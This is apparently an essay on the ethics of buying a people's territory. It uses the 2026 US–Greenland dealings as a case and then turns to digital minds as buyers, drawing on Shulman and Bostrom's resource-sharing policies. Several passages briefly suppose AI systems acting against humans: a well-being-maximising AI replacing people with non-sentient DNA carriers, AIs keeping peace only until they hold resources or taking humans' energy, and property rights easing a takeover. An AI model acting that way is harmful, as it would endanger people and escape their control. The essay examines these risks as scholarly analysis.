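By January 2026 American officials were internally discussing lump-sum payments to Greenlanders. *Trump administration mulls payments to sway Greenlanders to join US*, a Reuters report published by RTÉ, gives figures of $10,000 to $100,000 per person, with the highest amount totaling almost $6 billion. Officials had not settled what Greenlanders would have to do in return, and the report describes no formal offer. The idea could also seem degrading, according to the report.

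The White House was also threatening force. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told lawmakers that the aim was to buy Greenland, while the president's press secretary said that using the military was "always an option" (Axios, 2026, *Trump's Greenland threats leave allies sweating*). Greenland's mining minister, Naaja Nathanielsen, replied, "We want collaboration. We don't want to be Americans" (Beardsley, 2026, *Greenland minister rejects US overtures to buy the territory*). On 13 January Prime Minister Jens-Frederik Nielsen said, "Greenland is not for sale" (Thorsson, 2026, *‘We choose Denmark,’ Greenland PM says ahead of White House meeting*).

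Trump then threatened Denmark and seven other allies with tariffs unless they negotiated the transfer of Greenland. On 21 January he ruled out force and paused the tariffs (Fortune, 2026). In September he signed a security agreement with the Danish and Greenlandic prime ministers. *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs) reaffirms Danish sovereignty and recognises the Greenlanders as a people with a right to self-determination. It lets the United States expand its existing base, establish new defence areas at two named sites and propose others.

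Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. One mayor complained, "There are no benefits, no money to our society" (Brooks, Dazio and Manenkov, 2026, *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and US*). Nielsen answered complaints about the lack of money by saying that Greenland received its payment "in the form of protection". The Danish parliament ratified the agreement unanimously on 19 November (Jacobsen and Little, 2026, *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*). A week later Trump told reporters, "we got Greenland", which Danish officials called inaccurate (Percival, 2026, *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim*).

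The United States gained permission to use parts of Greenland for defence, while the islanders kept their homes and their government. A private buyer could not have acquired the land plot by plot, because Greenlanders own their houses but hold the land in common.

Greenlanders' refusal is weak evidence of how they would answer a generous offer made without threats. Paying each of them $10 million would cost $570 billion. Offering the money to every resident if a referendum passed would resemble promising a tax cut, while offering it only to those who voted yes would be bribery, and a much smaller sum might be enough.

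### Who can agree for a people?

A people needs a procedure for consenting to the sale of its territory, because no single owner can sign for it. The Fort Laramie treaty required the consent of three-quarters of the men and excluded women. Greenland's 2009 self-government law requires a referendum and the consent of both parliaments for independence. A procedure can also fail if the buyer controls who takes part. For example, a buyer that could first purchase citizenship, as investors did in Malta, might vote to accept its own offer.

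Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 islanders vote for the sale in a fair referendum. They have a reasonable case for transferring jurisdiction, since two governments can't both have the final say over the same place and one side has to lose. But unlike the losers in an ordinary election, who can try again next time, the minority may never get the island back. Two referendums five years apart, each with a three-quarters threshold, would at least show that the majority had not acted on a passing mood.

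The majority has a much weaker case for making the other 1,000 leave. If occupancy is an individual right, the majority cannot sell a dissenter's place on the island, just as it cannot sell her kidney. She should be able to stay under the new government, with full citizenship and protection against anyone making her surroundings unliveable.

This protection creates a problem for a buyer that needs the whole island empty. If the buyer values the island at $500 billion, or $50 million for each of its 10,000 inhabitants, and 9,999 of them accept $10 million each, the last resident could demand about $400 billion. She might sincerely be unwilling to leave at any price, but the buyer cannot easily tell that from hard bargaining. Governments building railways deal with such holdouts by compulsory purchase. A public need for the railway may justify forcing someone to move house, but it is harder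 to see how a private buyer's gain could justify forcing someone out of her country.

### People not yet born

Later generations have no say even in a unanimous sale. They cannot complain that they lost their homes, because they will never have lived on the island. Moore similarly argues that claims of occupancy weaken over time as the descendants of displaced people build their lives elsewhere. Many of the sellers' descendants would also never have existed without the sale, since their parents would have met other people.

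But the grandchildren would have no place where their people governed themselves. The present islanders inherited self-government, and we can think of them as trustees who may use the island but should pass on something comparable. On this view, the sellers would not be entitled to spend all the money. A common fund of $100 billion earning 4% above inflation could pay out $4 billion a year indefinitely, but it could not replace the grandchildren's country.

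A lease would respect the choices of the islanders' descendants better than a permanent sale, because they could decide whether to renew it. If the island is equally useful every year and the buyer discounts the future at 4% a year, the first 50 years account for about 86% of the value of having it forever. The buyer should therefore be willing to pay almost as much for a 50-year lease as for a permanent sale. A buyer that refused would need to explain why the remaining 14% was so important. It might fear having to move millions of digital minds when the lease ended in 2076, but that would be a good reason to choose a site where nobody wanted to return.

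By contrast, the Greenland agreement's preamble refers to reinforcing the "permanent nature" of the defence arrangements, which would still apply if Greenland became independent. Later Greenlanders will therefore inherit the bases, although this binds them much less than losing the island would.

### An equally good island

Instead of paying cash, the buyer could build another island with the same climate, soil and fishing, and move everyone there together as citizens of their own state. In Goodin's terms, this would be means-replacing compensation. The islanders would keep their school, ferry and parliament, and their grandchildren would still have a country.

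The new island would answer most of the objection based on self-determination. Nine has argued that a people whose territory becomes uninhabitable may have a claim to new territory so that it can go on governing itself, which assumes that self-government can survive a move. The new land must be empty, because any people the buyer removed from it would have the same objection.

A new island compensates less well for the loss of occupancy. A fisherman who has learned one coast over 40 years would have to learn another, and a widow could not visit the bay where she met her husband. The Sioux claim is also to particular hills, so an equal area of forest in another state would not satisfy it. The sacred-values experiments suggest that some people would find even a very generous substitute insulting.

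But people do become attached to new places. Historians usually say the Lakota, or western Sioux, arrived in the Black Hills in the late eighteenth century, although Lakota tradition places their origin there. If the historians are right, the hills became sacred to the Lakota within about a century. The islanders' great-grandchildren might love the new island as much as their ancestors loved the old one.

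A replacement island would therefore suit later generations best and the oldest residents worst. The buyer could allow for this by opening the new island at once and letting anyone who preferred the old one live there until death, with a working ferry and a doctor. The last of them might live another 80 years, and if the buyer would not wait that long, the islanders who wanted to stay would still have a good reason to refuse.

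## Whether a high price or a stronger need can lift the block

An islander who says she would not leave at any price may only be bargaining. If she means it literally, the buyer can still offer more money or argue that it needs the island far more than she does.

### What "at any price" can mean

She may mean that no sum is equivalent to the island. If so, *w*, the smallest payment that would leave her no worse off, does not exist, and the second premise of the argument for buyouts is false for her. This does not show that nobody may take the island, as Goodin accepted in the case of the London airport. It also does not show that she would be wrong to sell it, just as the violinist was not wrong to sell her instrument.

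A stronger meaning is that her claim has strict priority over gains of other kinds. No amount of extra income or pleasure, for any number of other people, could then outweigh it. But strict priority does not settle conflicts between claims of the same kind, such as those of two peoples who both need the island to live on. It also seems to rule out imposing even tiny risks for the sake of lesser gains. If keeping a home outranks every such gain, avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it seems to as well, and nobody could ever build a reservoir upstream of a village. A defender has to say how large the chance must be before the priority applies, and any answer will look somewhat arbitrary.

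She may also mean that her claim holds until the benefit to others reaches some threshold. Most people would not let a developer evict a family to save $1 million, but would let a government evict the same family to prevent a flood that would drown thousands. A threshold fits these judgments better than strict priority, although it is hard to explain why 1,000 lives would be enough and 999 would not.

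Thresholds are much less protective when the beneficiaries can be copied. As *Absolutist AI* (2023) warns, an AI system that ranked outcomes by well-being might believe that for any population of humans, some population of super-beneficiaries would be more valuable. A threshold of total well-being has the same weakness. Suppose each digital mind would gain a year of life from the island and the threshold is a million years. If there were one mind at first and the number of copies doubled every month, their total gain would pass the threshold in 20 months.

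The article considers training such a system to treat some group of humans as more valuable than any number of super-beneficiaries. The danger is that the system might look for a reason for this ranking, conclude that the reason is human DNA, and replace people with non-sentient creatures that have it.

It may be safer to compare claims one at a time instead of adding them up. Then a million minds that would each enjoy a little more computing time would not outweigh one islander who would lose her home. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse individual claims with collective ones, since a huge population can produce most of the world's well-being even if none of its members uses resources more efficiently than a human. Comparing claims one at a time removes the advantage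 of numbers, but it does not protect the islander from a single mind that would gain thousands of subjective years, or one that will die without the island.

### Raising the price

The islander receives the price, whereas a threshold concerns benefits to others, so a bigger offer alone does not show that the benefit is large enough. A buyer with a trillion dollars might pay $50 million for something it barely wants. But raising the price does help separate the objections. If the islander would accept $2 million and the buyer would pay up to $50 million, a price of $10 million gives her only a sixth of their combined gain, while $50 million gives her all of it.

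| Objection | $500 | $10 million | $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Desperation** | Strong, since only a desperate person would accept | Weaker, since comfortable people would accept too | Weaker still |
| **Exploitation** | Strong | Weaker, though the buyer keeps most of the gain | Gone, if the complaint is about the price |
| **Corruption** | Present | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| **Loss of equal standing** | Few people sell | Many people sell | Almost everyone except the rich sells |
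| **Dominance** | Money buys a few homes or votes | Money buys most of them | Money buys nearly all of them |

A poor islander is equally poor when she signs, whether the price is $500 or $50 million. But accepting $50 million does not suggest desperation the way accepting $500 does, and the larger sum means she will not be desperate afterwards.

A higher price does not answer the corruption argument, which is about how people value the island, because a buyer who offers five times as much still values it as something to buy. Dominance and harm to equal standing grow with the price because many more people sell, even though one sold vote does no more damage at $50 million than at $500.

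A very high price may also raise its own objection. According to *Does high pay equal "undue inducement"?* (2024), laws around the world limit pay for taking part in research, donating eggs or carrying a child, largely out of worry that high pay distorts people's decisions. In *More Money, More Problems?*, Ambuehl, Niederle and Roth (2015) asked people recruited online to judge descriptions of paid medical trials. A substantial minority thought high pay was coercive. They expected it to cause more regret, and thought more people would be better off without the chance to take part.

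Ambuehl and colleagues suggest that onlookers judge such offers partly by what they would want for themselves. Their model predicts that people will object to a payment only to the extent that it changes someone's decision, and will object more when the transaction is large. An offer of $50 million to leave home forever is large and meant to change people's minds, so we should expect many onlookers to dislike it. But this is evidence only about onlookers, and one who would never leave the island may assume that anyone who does has made a mistake.

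### A buyer with needs of its own

Writers on the limits of markets usually discuss buyers who want something they don't need. Disney wanted the Mounties' image, and Sandel's collector wanted a kidney for his mantelpiece. The main exception is the patient who will die without a transplant, and bans on selling kidneys are controversial largely because of such patients.

A digital mind could be in the patient's position. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if dying young is a great misfortune for someone who could have lived for centuries, minds erased to make room for newer ones would have an especially strong claim to resources. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) suggests that digital minds' claims could be morally justified even if meeting them left humans with too little to live on.

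Suppose the island's cheap power would let a million such minds run for 50 years, and that their owners will otherwise delete them next month. A rule that keeps the island off the market then deprives them of 50 million years of life, or 5,000 years for each islander it protects. Anyone who defends the rule should be able to justify it to those minds.

One answer is that the minds need electricity, not this particular island, just as a patient needs a kidney but has no claim to his neighbour's. If society owes the minds their survival, it should spread the cost through taxes. The burden would fall on the islanders only if no other site would work.

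Who caused the need also matters. If urgent need could lift the block, a company could acquire any island by creating a million minds with no place to run them and then citing their need. The deposit rule for new minds would prevent this. But if a company evades the rule, the minds are not to blame, and letting them die would be like letting children starve because their parents were reckless.

Such a conflict is easiest to avoid before anyone creates the minds. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument that humans have reason not to create beings whose claims would outrank their own. People who think morality is about making existing people happy, not adding happy people, can accept this without regret, because nobody misses out. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view would also give us no reason to protect future generations from climate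 change.

A claimant will seldom have both an urgent need and the money to pay a high price. A mind that its owner is about to delete probably has no money, and one with $100 billion can rent hardware elsewhere. A charity that had raised money to rescue a million minds might have both. But if the minds' need is great enough to justify moving the islanders, it would justify moving them even if the charity had no money. If the islanders were moved, the government would owe them generous help to resettle, as redress rather than as a price.

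Money could still make a difference, because an islander who can afford to resettle comfortably loses less, and a smaller loss is easier to outweigh. Money cannot override a claim that has strict priority over lesser gains, but a mind's need to survive can, because its survival is not a lesser gain than a human's home.

### Giving humans a ten-thousandth

Shulman and Bostrom think the two sides can avoid most of these conflicts. They compare three policies:

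- **Policy A:** humans get all resources.
- **Policy B:** super-beneficiaries get all resources.
- **Policy C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For someone who cares only about total well-being, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that for ordinary humans C may be at least 90% as good as A, because digital minds would make the world so rich. They favour C as a way to hedge against moral error, respect different moral views and avoid conflict.

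On these figures, C is attractive to anyone who does not know which side will win. If each side values its worst policy at zero, an even chance between A and B gives each side, on average, half of what it wants. Humans should prefer C to the gamble unless they are more than 90% sure of getting A, and utilitarians should prefer it unless they are more than 99.99% sure of getting B.

A protected human share would also remove much of the moral case for buyouts. If digital minds already had 99.99% of everything, they would increase their resources by only one part in 10,000 by buying out the humans. They might keep making offers, but they would lose very little if humans refused.

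Policy C would be disastrous if adopted too early. If the average human income is $15,000 a year, 0.01% of it is $1.50. With the same number of humans, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before a 0.01% share equalled what they have now, and a million-fold before it made them a hundred times richer. Until then, they would need a fixed minimum rather than a percentage.

The 90% figure is also open to doubt. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom do not argue for it. Presumably they think extra wealth benefits people less the richer they are, but the figure depends heavily on how fast the benefit shrinks. Suppose each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Cutting humanity's share from 100% to 0.01% then undoes about 13 doublings. For that to be a tenth of a person's well-being, the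 full share would have to be about 133 doublings, or a factor of about 10^40, above the point where life is barely worth living.

If well-being levels off once people are comfortable, 90% is much easier to reach. In an earlier paper, Bostrom himself had doubts about whether it levels off, because future humans might discover expensive new ways to be happy.

A utilitarian may also find C less satisfactory when the human share is counted in lives rather than as a percentage. If the available resources could support 10^20 digital lives, the human share would displace 10^16 of them, or more than a million for every human alive today.

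Bostrom and Shulman later suggested several minimum shares, listed here from the one they find most plausible to the one they find least plausible. First, everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life. Second, everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. For eight billion people, this comes to 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of the human share under C. Third, humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, such as 10%, which is a thousand times its share under C.

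They also observe that people who want to maximise total well-being do not care where or when it occurs, so their share could lie mostly in distant galaxies. In the long run, humans could therefore keep the whole Earth, including the island, with almost no loss to anyone. The difficult period is before digital minds can use resources elsewhere.

The compromise also has to last. Once digital minds hold nearly everything, they no longer face a gamble and lose their reason to accept C. Shulman and Bostrom think making the compromise last is harder than describing a future in which both sides do well.

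### Control and place

Even a secure 0.01% of the world's wealth would not give humans political control. Humans could live well on a small share of the wealth, but with only a small share of the votes they might never win anything. A digital supermajority would write the property laws that the human share depended on.

People can sometimes keep their property without political power. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein observe that American courts enforce the contracts of non-citizens and foreign companies, even though both groups lack some or all political rights. Few governments tax these groups so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. They use the example to ask whether AIs with property also need votes, but outvoted humans would be in much the same position as non-citizens and foreign companies.

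This protection lasts only while humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs might keep the peace to buy resources from humans, but only until the AIs had acquired those resources. A complete buyout would bring that point closer, and human safety would then depend on human labour remaining valuable.

Human labor might remain valuable even if AIs were better at every job. An AI short of computer chips could hire people for some tasks and save its chips for its most important work. But people need energy, so an AI short of energy would have reason to do the work itself and take the power that humans use. A buyer that wants an island for its cheap electricity may well be short of energy. Humans would therefore be wise to protect part of their share from sale as well as from seizure.

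A percentage also does not specify what humans get. A digital majority could provide 0.01% of the world's wealth as flats in Nevada and still take the island. To keep a particular homeland, humans would need both an agreement that named it and the means to enforce that agreement. The Sioux had such an agreement for the Black Hills but could not enforce it.

### Turning the offers round

A block that protects only humans may be a form of prejudice. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and they propose two principles to guard against such prejudice. Both apply to beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two such beings have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination,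 they have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence.

Equal status does not always require equal treatment. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* gives the example of disability benefits, which few people consider unfair to those who do not receive them. The same reasoning supports a larger basic income for humans than for digital minds.

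We can test the blocks for bias by imagining human buyers and digital sellers:

| Human entitlement | Digital counterpart | Does the reason for the block still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| **Guaranteed income** | Guaranteed running time | Yes, because a mind that sells it and loses the money may cease to exist |
| **Vote** | A digital citizen's vote | Yes, because the seller gives up an equal say in the laws |
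| **Homeland** | A virtual world where a digital community grew up | Only if the community could not move its world intact |

If engineers can copy the virtual world to other hardware with nothing lost, a developer who pays for the move lets the community keep its world intact, which no buyer could do for the islanders. Treating the two groups differently is therefore not biased, because their losses differ.

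Digital minds may need some blocks more than humans do. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs, even those as capable as adult humans. A developer may have engineered the consent, or one unusually compliant mind may copy itself until its copies form an enormous exploited underclass. A man who would sell his guaranteed income for $500 makes one bad bargain, but copies of a digital mind that would sell its running time for $500 could soon make the same bargain a million times.

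*AI welfare vs. AI rights* argues, by contrast, that AIs as capable as adult humans need legal liberty to pursue their own interests, and that merely protecting them would be paternalistic. A narrow block is compatible with most of this argument, because a mind that may not sell its last guarantee of survival can still sell its labour, its inventions and everything else it owns.

Digital minds pose a harder problem because they may have no entitlements to protect. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imagined AI whose mind resembles an ordinary adult human's. She may not vote, own property or make contracts of her own accord, and her developer does not let her express political views. Nobody needs to buy these entitlements from Emma because she doesn't have them, so a ban on buying votes and homes would do nothing for her, even though it would apply to everyone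 equally.

The substrate principle may not help her either. It applies only to beings with the same conscious experience, so someone who thinks consciousness requires biological neurons could accept the principle and still deny her any entitlement. Public opinion may also be slow to change. In Caviola and Saad's survey of experts, the median forecasts were that half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds, but only 30% would support further civil rights.

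Recent proposals support property rights for AIs more than political rights. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for injuries, but they take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. They oppose giving AIs rights to reproduce, to improve themselves or to have comprehensive privacy. They judge all these rights by how they affect human safety and say that AI welfare may eventually matter too, so their proposal does not settle what digital minds deserve.

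Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* adds an economic argument. AIs that can keep what they earn have a reason to work hard and invent things. Even if AIs consumed half of all resources, humans would come out ahead once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If the rights raised growth by two percentage points a year, that would take about 35 years. To address inequality, the paper proposes taxing and redistributing large fortunes whether humans or AIs hold them, which treats both alike, as the non-discrimination principles require.

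Property can still lead to political power. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) suggests that AIs could together hold enough assets to affect political outcomes or withhold resources from humans, and that current law may be able to offer AIs little more than continuing contracts and limited spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports property rights but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Corporations are a precedent. They could already own property when the US Supreme Court affirmed their right to free speech in 2010 and extended religious freedom to privately held ones in 2014 (*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, 2025).

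A ban on buying votes would not stop rich digital minds from spending freely on elections. Forbidding them to own property might, but it would fail the test for bias, since nobody proposes the same rule for human billionaires. Bostrom and Shulman point to campaign finance laws, which may restrict what billionaires and corporations spend on political speech. Such a limit would pass the test if it applied equally to humans and digital minds.
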